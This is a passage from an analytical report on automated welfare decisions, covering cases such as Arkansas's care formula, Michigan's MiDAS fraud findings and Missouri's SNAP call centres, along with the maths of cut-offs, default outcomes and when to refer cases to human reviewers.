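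The federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained in writing why it was cutting them. The state rewrote its notices and kept using the formula. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The court protected the seven plaintiffs immediately, and in May 2018 it barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The original public notice had not explained how significant the change was.

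The state couldn't simply return to the old method. A federal Medicaid official wrote that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state then issued an emergency rule, and the trial court held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). These rulings concerned notice and procedure and did not settle whether the formula measured need well.

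Arkansas switched to another system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by TechTonic Justice, the organisation of the plaintiffs' lawyer, describes the new system as technically simpler. But the system still ruled 30% of participants ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Three of them sued state officials. The case ended in a $460,000 settlement and an agreement to improve the programme for about 11,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). Most of what the claimants won concerned notices and appeals.

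### Weak data and weak questions

Idaho built its own formula to set yearly budgets for people with developmental disabilities. After the state introduced a new version around 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42%. Officials refused to disclose the calculation, calling it a trade secret, and in 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Lecher reports that the court case revealed the state had thrown away most of its deeply flawed records and built the formula from the rest.

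Discarding bad records can bias a formula if the people in them differ from the people who remain. Someone with five conditions and three care providers has more paperwork that could go missing than someone with one of each. If such people drop out, the formula is based on the costs of simpler cases but sets budgets for everyone. A basic check would compare its predictions with the actual needs of people whose records were not used to build it, and repeat the comparison as wages and services change. In 2016 the federal court ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the state agreed to build a better one. The secrecy continued after the old formula was dropped, and Osman and colleagues report that in 2023 the publisher of Idaho's assessment questionnaire threatened not to renew its contract if the manual was released without sufficient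 protections.

The homelessness questionnaire VI-SPDAT shows how the questions themselves can cause problems. It asks mostly yes-or-no questions about health, drug use, violence and time on the street, and gives a single adult between 0 and 17 points. A score of 8 or more suggests permanent housing with support. People have to disclose painful or illegal things to a stranger to get a high score, so a guarded person can look less vulnerable than a frank one. In 2018 the psychologist Molly Brown and colleagues studied its use in a Midwestern county and found problems with its reliability and validity. The type of housing people received significantly predicted whether they would return to homeless services, but their scores did not.

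OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, began to phase it out at the end of 2020. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had already replaced it that year with a statistical model that uses county records of things such as hospital care and jail. People no longer have to answer the questions, but someone who has avoided hospitals or just moved to the county has few records there and may score too low.

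### Errors near the cut-off

Even a well-designed assessment has some random error, because people have good and bad days and assessors interpret answers differently. Suppose a person's true score is 52, the cut-off is 50, and the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 4. The cut-off is (50 − 52) / 4 = −0.5 standard errors from the true score. If the errors follow a bell curve, this person has a 31% chance of being refused despite qualifying. Someone with a true score of 60 has a chance of less than 1%, so wrong decisions are concentrated near the cut-off.

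A second assessment helps somewhat. Averaging two independent scores reduces the standard error to 4 / √2, or about 2.8, and lowers the chance of a wrongful denial to 24%. The agency can get almost all of this benefit by reassessing only the people whose first score was close to the cut-off. Mississippi is more generous to claimants and gives an additional review to those who score 45 to 49 against its cut-off of 50. The last row of the table assumes that this review is a complete new assessment and that the person needs to pass only one of the two. The last column assumes that first scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

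| Rule | Refused despite a true score of 52 | Accepted despite a true score of 48 | Extra assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 31% | 31% | none |
| Two for everyone, averaged | 24% | 24% | 100% |
| Second only if the first is 46–54, averaged | 24% | 24% | 8% |
| Second only if the first is just below 50, one pass is enough | 12% | 45% | 5% |

The last rule cuts wrongful denials the most, but only by accepting more people who don't qualify. That is probably a good trade when applicants can't get out of bed alone. The costs in the last column are probably also too low, since people who apply for home care tend to have real difficulties and may cluster around the cutoff. Reassessment also takes time, and *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) found that longer waits for a disability decision reduced applicants' later employment and earnings. An agency could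 avoid some of the harm from delay by continuing existing care until the second visit.

Graded support makes errors smaller but not rarer. If everyone above 50 gets 20 hours of care a week and everyone below gets none, a person with a true score of 52 loses all 20 hours in 31% of assessments, an average error of about 6 hours. If support instead rises steadily from 0 hours at a score of 40 to 20 hours at 60, the same person is due 12 hours and will typically get between 8 and 16, an average error of about 3, with almost no risk of getting nothing. The total cost is unchanged if scores between 40 and 60 are evenly spread. But someone with a true score of 52 who used to pass the test now gets 12 hours instead of 20, which may not be enough to stay at home. Graded support also suits some programmes better than others. States can vary the hours of Medicaid home care, but federal law makes eligibility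 a yes-or-no question.

Sorting people into a few broad groups, as Arkansas did, differs from grading because it replaces one cut-off with several, each with people close to it.

### Whether a formula is fairer

A formula fixes the leniency term a in the examiner model at one value for everyone. Ignoring random error, suppose 1,000 people have a true score of 52, and half the examiners score 4 points too low and half 4 points too high. The examiners wrongly refuse about 500 of these people. An accurate formula refuses none of them, while an equally consistent formula that scores 4 points too low refuses all 1,000.

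Appeals also work differently under a formula. Disability applicants who met a strict examiner could later reach a judge who weighed the evidence again, which is partly why the examiner affected 60% of first decisions but only 23% of final ones. In Arkansas, 9 of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. Some of those who lost may have had correct results. But someone whose hours were too low because the software ignored diabetes had no way of knowing that, and repeating the calculation would have given the same result.

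A formula also leaves some variation between assessors, who still choose between a 3 and a 4. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, told Lecher that the same people got very different scores on different visits even though their condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens.

There is still a serious fairness argument for standard scores. Carney explains that Australia's disability insurance agency wanted them partly because applicants with a good set of recent medical reports had an advantage over those without. A nurse who asks everyone the same questions can reduce that advantage. A fault in a shared formula is also easier to prove than one in a nurse's judgment. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that algorithms leave patterns outsiders can check because they treat thousands of cases identically. Fries could recalculate Jacobs's result exactly,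 which would have been impossible if it had rested on a nurse's impression from 2015. One correction to the software could also help everyone with diabetes.

The faults in Arkansas came to light only through the lawsuits, but a formula can be tested before it is used. In 2018 Missouri published a draft of a new home-care formula, and Upturn, the research group behind *Calculated Need*, worked with local legal aid lawyers to estimate its effect on people already in the programme. They found that 66% would lose eligibility. The state revised the formula, and its consultant then estimated that the number of eligible people would fall by 19%. These tests did not measure who needed care, but they exposed the largest cuts before anyone lost a carer. Missouri introduced the final version in October 2024 and did not report any test of it.

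## What happens when information is missing or nobody replies

A home-care formula can't score a blank answer, and a means test can't compare a missing payslip with a threshold. Agencies also send millions of letters and forms that nobody answers. The system still has to do something when the deadline passes, and whatever it does is its default outcome. Somebody chose that outcome, even if only as a setting that a programmer had to fill in.

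An empty field doesn't show why the information is missing. One claimant ignores a letter because she has found a job and no longer needs the money. Another has moved, can't read the letter, or has posted the form to an office that hasn't opened it yet.

### Choosing the default

An agency has at least six options, and they put the cost of the missing fact on different people.

| Default outcome | What happens after the deadline | Who bears most of the cost |
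|---|---|---|
| Deny | The agency refuses the application or closes the case | Entitled claimants, who go without and must apply again |
| Suspend | Payments stop, but the case stays open | Entitled claimants, until they reply and receive arrears |
| Continue | Payments go on unchanged | The agency, where the claimant no longer qualifies |
| Pay provisionally | The agency pays now and corrects the amount later | Claimants who may have to repay, and the agency if they can't |
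| Ask again | Staff or software send a reminder or extend the deadline | The agency in staff time, and new applicants who wait longer |
| Look the fact up | The agency searches other records | The agency, plus any claimant whose record is wrong |

The first option produces a procedural denial, which is a refusal for an incomplete step, such as a missed interview, rather than for ineligibility.

The choice between stopping and continuing depends on how many of the people who don't reply are still entitled. Call that share q. Let k be the harm of withholding a dollar from someone entitled to it, measured against the harm of paying a dollar to someone who isn't. For equal payments, continuing does less harm than stopping when

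q × k > 1 − q, or q > 1 / (1 + k).

If wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly continuing one, the agency should keep paying when more than half of the claimants who don't reply are entitled. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, it should keep paying when more than a quarter are. People will disagree about how much worse it is, but an agency can estimate the share who are entitled by tracing a random sample of, say, 200 people who didn't reply. Asking again may still be better than either stopping or continuing payment, since it costs little and some replies will show whether the claimant is entitled.

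### No reply as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency drew a much stronger conclusion from a missing reply. Its automated system, MiDAS, went live in 2013, after a recession in which the state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3%. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS searched for conflicts between claimants' and employers' reports, then sent claimants a questionnaire. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) says the questionnaire was meant to resolve both the conflict and any potential "intentional misrepresentation".

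According to the claimants who later sued, people had ten days to answer a questionnaire, and MiDAS recorded fraud if they did not reply. A federal appeals court set out their account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits, and some of the cases dated back to 2007, as Government Technology reports. After a fraud finding, the agency could demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds.

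Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system produced 53,633 fraud findings. The state re-examined some of those the computer had made alone, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of them were wrong. The state then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was much lower in the cases involving staff, though still too high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

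In 72% of those 6,872 reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Australia averaged annual income under Robodebt. MiDAS then inferred fraud from missed questionnaires, which was a weak inference because a missed questionnaire can't establish that anyone meant to deceive the agency. Even a real debt isn't fraud if the overpayment was honest. The agency could have chosen a milder default, such as recording the conflict as unresolved and leaving any accusation to an investigator with evidence of intent. This would have used staff time and let some fraud go unpunished.

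The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A $20 million class action settlement followed, after claimants had waited nearly nine years.

### Losing people at each step

Under most strict defaults, a missing document or reply ends the case without any accusation. People leave benefit programmes for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how many leave because of the paperwork. Indiana provides unusually good evidence on this question. In 2007, the state hired IBM to run a new system that replaced caseworkers with a website and hotline. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the new burdens, including zero tolerance for errors, a requirement to resubmit all eligibility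 documents, and long waits on the phone.

IBM's system had reached two-thirds of Indiana's counties, with 48% of the caseload, when the state halted it in 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this unfinished rollout to estimate the system's effect. They compared changes in enrolment over the same period in counties with and without the system, assuming that enrolment in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it had before. Using records on nearly 3 million recipients, they found that after one year the system had reduced enrolment by 15% in SNAP (food aid), 24% in TANF (cash aid for poor families with children) and 4% in Medicaid.

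New enrolments fell by similar proportions in all three programmes. The programmes differed mainly in how many existing recipients left. Wu and Meyer attribute this difference largely to how demanding each programme's renewals were. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

Economists sometimes defend such burdens by arguing that people who don't much need the help won't bother to apply. Wu and Meyer found some support for this among new applicants, since those the system kept out were less needy than average. But at renewal, the people who dropped out had lower incomes and less education, and were more often disabled. Wu and Meyer think paperwork drives away both people with little need and people who can't cope with it, and that the first group is more common among new applicants and the second at renewal.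 Their study measures enrolment, not wrongful denials, so some of those who left may not have qualified. Even so, the findings are a good reason to be more lenient with an existing recipient who misses a form than with a new applicant who does the same.

From June 2018, Arkansas required some adults on Medicaid, beginning with those aged 30 to 49, to spend 80 hours a month on work or another approved activity unless they were exempt. The state used its own records to excuse roughly two-thirds of them from reporting. The rest had to log their hours every month, at first only through a website, and anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the next year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage in 2018. A federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

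The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for a 2019 study in the New England Journal of Medicine. Among Arkansans in the affected age group, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, and employment did not increase significantly. More than 95% of the people covered by the policy already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so it could have changed the behaviour of fewer than one in twenty. A third had heard nothing about it. For nearly everyone, the rule was a test of whether they could report their work, and people who did not report were treated by default as not working.

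### When the agency doesn't answer

A claimant can also miss a step because the agency made it impossible. SNAP applicants in the United States must complete an interview within 30 days. Missouri has federal permission not to schedule these interviews, so it sends each applicant a letter telling them to call a call centre. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses records from the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell* to show how badly this worked. One plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. Legal aid workers waited in the queue for hours before the line cut them off, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Up to half of all denials were procedural.

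The judge held that the state was wrongfully denying benefits and violating applicants' right to due process, because refusals depended on whether people could get through to the call centre. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first time a court had made such a finding about a call centre. They call the problem "emergent arbitrariness", since it arises from the interaction of staffing, call lengths and callers' behaviour, rather than from a mistake in a formula that a programmer could correct.

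Missouri had 200 to 300 staff, who also did other work, and estimated that it needed more than 400 on the phones alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. Daw and colleagues think it probably used a standard formula called Erlang-A, the only one they found in federal guidance. Erlang-A predicts waiting times from the number of calls, their average length, the number of staff and how long callers wait before hanging up. It assumes that callers who hang up won't call back. This is reasonable for a shop, whose customers can buy elsewhere, but someone who needs food aid will call again.

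As a simplified example, suppose 600 people need an interview, callers abandon 57% of calls (about the rate at Missouri's busier centres), and 80% of those who hang up try again. Each call leads to another with probability 0.57 × 0.8 = 0.456, so the average person makes 1 / (1 − 0.456) = 1.84 calls. The 600 people make about 1,100 calls, and 21% of them never get an interview. Erlang-A would treat these calls as coming from 1,100 separate customers and count every abandoned call as a reduction in the workload.

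The model that Daw and colleagues built adds four ways for people to return. Some who hang up call back within hours and others after days. Some get through but have to ring again with another document. Those who succeed come back for an interview when their benefits are due for renewal, which the model puts at every six months. If a call centre stays overloaded for long enough, its daily average settles at

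people lost = new applicants + renewals due − interviews successfully completed.

Hiring staff, shortening calls and settling more cases in a single call all raise the last term. In the model, the same small percentage improvement in any of the three reduces procedural denials by the same amount. Each success also adds a future renewal, which offsets part of the gain.

One Missouri centre had 52 staff and received about 2,900 calls a day, of which only about 620 came from people newly seeking benefits, according to the model's estimates. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours on average. Bringing the average wait below a minute would take 125 staff according to Erlang-A and 194 according to the new model. Across four centres, the shortfall in Erlang-A's figures ranges from nothing to 84%. The highest figure deserves little weight because it comes from a quiet centre where Erlang-A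 fitted the waiting times very poorly. That centre received 228 calls a day of about 21 minutes each, which would keep only nine people busy. The records also don't identify repeat calls, so Daw and colleagues had to assume how often people ring back and test a range of values. It is therefore much more certain that Erlang-A underestimates the staff needed than by how much.

They then looked for cheaper remedies at the centre with 52 staff. Without hiring anyone, the state could reach its target by making calls 75% shorter, or by renewing benefits once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. A 75% cut would leave five and a half minutes for an interview about a household's income, rent and members, which doesn't seem realistic. Annual renewal looks easier, but it may require a change in federal policy. Changes in income would also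 go unnoticed for longer, which gives states that face penalties for payment errors a reason to reject it.

### Forms that arrived on time

New Zealand openly planned what would happen when people didn't reply, but it still stopped paying some people who had replied. From March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development had to check the circumstances of some 330,000 people every year, including many who were disabled or retired. Under the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the system would renew most benefits automatically if the client confirmed that nothing had changed, and a staff member would deal with any change the client reported. If the client didn't provide the required information, the benefit would "automatically stop on the review date".

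The plan included some tolerance. Clients would get at least 20 working days' notice, and staff could extend the deadline by up to 20 more working days or excuse someone who couldn't respond. *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Regulations 2025* (Office of the Minister for Social Development and Employment, 2025) exempted people in residential care, those in hospital for more than 13 weeks and those caught in an emergency. The ministry expected to save NZ$238 million over five years, but that figure doesn't separate people who no longer qualified from people who failed to reply. The ministry's quality panel complained that the proposal lacked data on how many staff the reviews would need if done by hand.

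The Ministry of Social Development had expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but around 80% did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Staff therefore had more than twice as many cases to work through as expected. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that only 46% of the reviews came in digitally and that a software patch disrupted the emails telling people they had a letter waiting. Forms piled up, deadlines passed, and payments stopped for people whose replies were still in the backlog. The ministry had to check 51,000 files individually to find them. It counted 2,460 people on main benefits, who were owed an average of NZ$390, and 11,990 people on supplementary payments, who were owed NZ$140. Some people were in both groups, and some got their payments back before the next one was due.

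A separate error cost 16,270 pensioners their winter energy payments. The ministry had never intended the reviews to affect these payments, but nobody had written the exclusion into the law. A staff member asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the payments began, and senior leaders learned of the full problem on 13 August. In the meantime the ministry told people who asked that the system was working as intended.

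How much of this was automation's fault is debatable. The Public Service Association, the union for government workers, blames job cuts and a rushed law, and warns in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that more automation will make things worse. Clerks applying the same law would also have stopped the energy payments, though perhaps one of them would have asked why before the number reached 16,000. The ministry also says that automation makes those payments possible, since processing them by hand would take 600 staff two months (RNZ, 2025). Automation is more clearly at fault in the backlog, because payments stopped on a set date whether or not anyone had read the reply, and staff had to act to prevent it. A rule that blocked suspension whenever an unread form was on file would have protected most of those caught in the backlog, though it would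 have allowed some wrongful payments while staff caught up.

### Renewing from records

The surest way to avoid dropping people for not replying is to use a process that doesn't require a reply. For years, federal rules have required US states to try to renew Medicaid coverage using data they already hold before sending anyone a form. If the records show that a person still qualifies, their coverage continues without a form.

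Small differences at each renewal compound. If 90% of eligible people complete each renewal, 66% (0.9⁴) remain after four. If the agency instead uses data to renew 60% of cases automatically, and 90% of the rest reply, 96% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) get through each renewal and 85% (0.96⁴) remain after four.

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance at every renewal. In practice, the same people tend to have easily matched records each time. If 60% of claimants always renew automatically and the other 40% always have to reply, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 86% remain in total, almost the same as before. But an agency that reports only this total will miss that nobody with a steady job and tidy records drops out, while about a third of people with irregular earnings or informal work do.

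The calculation will soon matter for millions of people. A federal law of July 2025 introduces work requirements like those in Arkansas for most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, in most cases from January 2027. States must also renew these adults' eligibility every six months, so four renewals will take two years. States must first check reliable data such as payroll records, where possible without asking the person for anything. If the data are not enough to decide, the state must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, and an existing recipient stays covered in the meantime.

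The law also includes an income test that software can check. A person complies if they earn at least $580 in a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, so a wage record can replace a log of hours. For seasonal workers, the state averages income over six months. This helps a fruit picker who earned everything in the summer keep health insurance in the winter, although similar averaging created false debts in Australia. Employers' wage reports still miss most self-employment and cash work, and no payroll database will show that someone is exempt because they look after a disabled relative. These people will have to answer the notice, as they did in Arkansas.

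New Zealand's ministry planned to renew its main unemployment benefit automatically but to leave any refusal to a staff member, according to RNZ (2025). Software can then approve people quickly, and if a data match fails, the case goes to a person instead of being refused automatically. This works only while there are enough staff to handle the cases the software can't renew, and wrong approvals still go through unreviewed.

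### Easier interviews

Some facts aren't in any record, so the agency has to ask for them, but it can make answering easier. In Los Angeles, where about 30% of SNAP denials in 2018–2019 were procedural, researchers tested on-demand interviews, which let applicants ring when it suited them. According to a summary by Daw and colleagues, approvals rose by 6% and long-term participation by 2%. A trial in Boulder County, Colorado, compared text messages about flexible interviews with reminders by post. People who got the texts were 10% more likely to complete the interview, and did so earlier.

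In theory, Missouri's applicants could also ring when it suited them, but on-demand interviews help only if someone answers the phone. Text reminders that prompt more people to call will lengthen the queue at an already overloaded call centre. Reminders are probably the cheapest measure in this area for an agency with spare capacity, but an overloaded agency should first spend the money on answering calls or removing the need for them.

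### What automatic provision can't do

Norway goes further and pays child benefit to many parents who never apply. The welfare agency's system finds new parents in the national resident register and starts the payments. *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) treats this benefit as representative of the many government systems that run on register data. The benefit's rules are simple and the register holds enough data to automate most cases, but many parents still don't receive it automatically.

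Larsson and Haldar argue that the difficulty is general. Ideally, automatic provision would pay only people who are entitled, include everyone who is entitled, and carry out whatever policy the legislature prefers, regardless of what the computer system requires. They hold that an agency can achieve any two of these goals but never all three. Take a benefit for parents who live with their child most of the time, in a country whose register lists only one address per child. If the system pays only where the register is conclusive, it pays no one wrongly but leaves out families with shared care. If it pays every parent who might qualify, it includes those families but also pays some parents who don't qualify. The legislature could avoid both problems by paying whichever parent shares the child's registered address, but it would then have changed its policy to fit the database.

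Better registers would make the conflict less severe, and a simple universal benefit may be good policy anyway. The argument is also weaker against a mixed system, in which software pays the clear cases and everyone else can apply to a caseworker. The agency must then keep taking applications from a minority of claimants, many with complicated lives, after most people no longer need to apply. Larsson and Haldar warn that a fully automatic system may leave the people it overlooks with no way to try to claim. A family missing from the register won't get a letter, a deadline or a refusal, so its exclusion won't appear in counts of missed deadlines or refused claims.

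## Choosing which cases to decide automatically

Someone has to decide how clear a case must be for software to settle it rather than leave it to staff. If the threshold is too low, the system makes many mistakes very quickly, while a threshold that is too high leaves staff with more cases than they can handle, so claimants wait. Deferral means leaving a case undecided and either passing it to a person or asking for more facts. There is a standard formula for when to defer.

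### When a review is worth its price

Let p be the probability that a claimant is eligible, given everything in the file. A wrongful denial costs D, a wrongful payment costs A and a review by staff costs r. Suppose for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are then:

- approve: (1 − p) × A
- deny: p × D
- refer to staff: r

Approving costs no more than a review when (1 − p) × A ≤ r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − r/A. Denying costs no more than a review when p ≤ r/D. Staff review everyone in between.

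This is a version of Chow's 1970 reject rule, in which "reject" means that the computer declines to answer, not that it turns the claimant down. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the basic form, in which one number, c, determines both limits. The computer answers yes above 1 − c, answers no below c, and gives no answer in between. Benefit decisions need the two limits to be set separately, because a wrong yes and a wrong no do different amounts of harm.

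If D = 1,000, A = 400 and r = 40, the system approves claims when p is at least 1 − 40/400 = 0.90 and denies them when p is at most 40/1,000 = 0.04. A claimant with a 10% chance of being eligible still gets a review, because refusing would cost 100 on average and the review costs 40. If a review cost more than about 286, it would never be worthwhile, and the system should approve anyone above p = 0.29. This is the earlier rule for claimants who don't reply, with a wrongful denial 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

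The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. Suppose it ignores the eviction and the debts and counts only the 100 it spends on handling the complaint. The limit for refusals then rises from 0.04 to 40/100 = 0.40, even though the software's predictions haven't changed. Each refusal at that limit does 400 of harm on average to save a review that costs 40, yet the system is efficient by the agency's own accounts.

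### Fallible reviewers, waiting and short staffing

Reviewers also make mistakes (a later section covers how often). If they get 10% of cases wrong, for eligible and ineligible claimants alike, a referral costs r + 0.1 × (p × D + (1 − p) × A). At p = 0.5, that is 40 + 0.1 × (500 + 200) = 110. This is still less than the 200 it costs to approve, but reviewers' errors make review worthwhile for fewer people. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that referring a set of cases makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers are right more often than the software on those cases.

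The harm from waiting should also count against a review. The study of disability applicants by Autor, Maestas and colleagues suggests that a correct decision can still do lasting harm if it comes late. Suppose the wait does 60 units of harm to an eligible claimant and none to an ineligible one. The limit for approval then drops from 0.90 to 0.78, while the limit for refusal barely moves. This kind of delay therefore mainly supports approving people sooner.

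Then there is review capacity, the number of cases that staff can examine properly in a given time. Yu and colleagues show that an agency with time for only k reviews should spend them on the k cases where a review saves the most. This is equivalent to raising the price of a review until the queue fits the staff. The table applies each change separately to 1,000 claims whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. (Real claims bunch up near the ends, so the true number of reviews should be lower.)

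| Assumption | Deny up to | Approve from | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs counted, perfect reviewers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 860 |
| Agency counts only 100 of the claimant's loss | 0.40 | 0.90 | 500 |
| Reviewers err in 10% of cases | 0.09 | 0.70 | 611 |
| Waiting costs eligible claimants 60 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 740 |
| Staff have time for only 300 reviews | 0.20 | 0.50 | 300 |

In the last row, the agency acts as if a review cost 200. Compared with the first row, wrongful denials rise from about 1 to 20, and wrongful payments from 5 to 125. Reviewing the next case in the queue would save 200 and cost 40 in staff time, so the agency should hire more reviewers if it can. If it can't, it should at least know that it refuses someone with a 15% chance of being eligible because it is short of staff, not because of the strength of the evidence.

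### When the probabilities are wrong

All this assumes that p is correct. In a calibrated system, about 90% of the people given a 90% chance of being eligible turn out to be eligible. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is usually missing in real problems. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge impossible in practice.

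The agency doesn't need exact probabilities, since it would make the same decision whether a claimant's true chance of being eligible was 93% or 97%. Errors matter when they put claimants on the wrong side of a limit. Suppose the system gives each claimant in a group a 3% chance of being eligible, but 15% of them are. It refuses them all, at an average cost of 150 each, when reviewing a case would have cost 40.

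Staff can check for this by examining a random sample of automatic refusals, but small samples prove little. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of the people refused are entitled, the agency needs about 74 sampled refusals without a single mistake. It would need another 74 to be as confident about refugees, and another 74 for the self-employed. If it has records on only 20 people in a group and got all 20 right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Having few records on a group can therefore be enough reason to refer its members to staff, even when the system is very confident about their cases.

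A better predictor doesn't necessarily fix this. Yu and colleagues worked with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. A miss carried a penalty of 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert's review 1, so days predicted to be safe needed a review whenever the risk of error exceeded 1%. They trained a second model to spot the first one's errors. It ranked the risky days slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but using it sent 44% of days to experts instead of 31% and raised the average daily penalty from 0.416 to 0.567. Estimating a risk near 1% from 1,195 examples was evidently too hard.

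Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that audit medical records. One was right in 72.8% of cases and another in 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. An agency choosing between products should ask for this review rate, measured on its own claims, as well as for accuracy.

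Cases unlike the training data are harder still. A model trained on factory workers may give a confident score to its first delivery rider. Yu and colleagues added a check that measures how far each case lies from the training data and treats distant cases as having at least a 50% chance of error. When they applied their model to ten other river stations, the check sent every case to an expert. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The check detected that the rivers were unfamiliar but didn't identify which days needed attention. An agency that extends a system to a new region could likewise have every case from that region sent for review.

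### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities. For a 90% target, it works roughly like this:

1. Take past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. Find the value that about 90% of the results do not exceed.
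4. For a new claimant, calculate the same quantity for "eligible" and for "ineligible", and keep each answer that does not exceed this value.

The software decides a case if only one answer remains, and sends it to staff if both or neither remain. If new claimants resemble the old ones, the remaining answers will include the correct one at least 90% of the time over many claimants, however poor the model is.

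The guarantee is an average over everyone, so a system can meet it while failing everyone in a small group. If a data match marks 1,000 people as ineligible, 60 of them wrongly, a system that keeps the right answer for 902 of the 940 ineligible people and none of the 60 eligible ones still meets the target, with an overall rate of 90.2%. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found failures nearly this bad on real data, with the rarer answer kept in under 1% of the cases where it was correct.

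The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each answer. Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of data, from credit card defaults to truck breakdowns, though none on benefit claims. Separate cut-offs raised the rate for the rarer answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points. In the example, a 90% target would still allow the system to lose the right answer for 6 of the 60. The target is not guaranteed for any particular claimant, or for a group such as carers unless the agency has enough past cases to give that group its own cut-off. Meeting the target also doesn't mean that 90% of automatic refusals are correct.

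### Finding payment errors in American food aid

The new penalties for SNAP payment errors probably create the strongest pressure to ration reviews well. A state with an error rate between 6% and 8% will pay 5% of its benefit bill, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), and states with higher rates will pay more. APHSA calculates from the 2025 figures that ten states will avoid the first year of payments and 36 may have to pay from fiscal 2028. Another seven get a delay because their rates are above 13.33%. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) lists Alaska among them, with a rate of over 23%. A state that lowered its error rate from 14% to 12% could therefore lose its delay and pay sooner.

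The error rate is uncertain because auditors estimate it from a random sample of cases. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that what a state owes will fluctuate considerably from year to year through chance alone. Congress may also postpone the payments. Congressional negotiators released a deal on 6 December that would give states two more years (Henderson, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, 2026), but it was not yet law two days later (Marketplace, *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors*, 2026).

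Having an experienced colleague check a caseworker's decision before any money goes out can lower the error rate. Staff can't check every case, so *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways of choosing which to check. A risk score, trained on federal audits from 2022 and 2023, ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The simulation used 2024 cases from the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC, 27 of which started with error rates of 6% or higher.

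| | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | chosen parts of a high-risk case | one possible discrepancy |
| Assumed time | 10 minutes per part | 5 minutes per flag |
| Assumed chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 |

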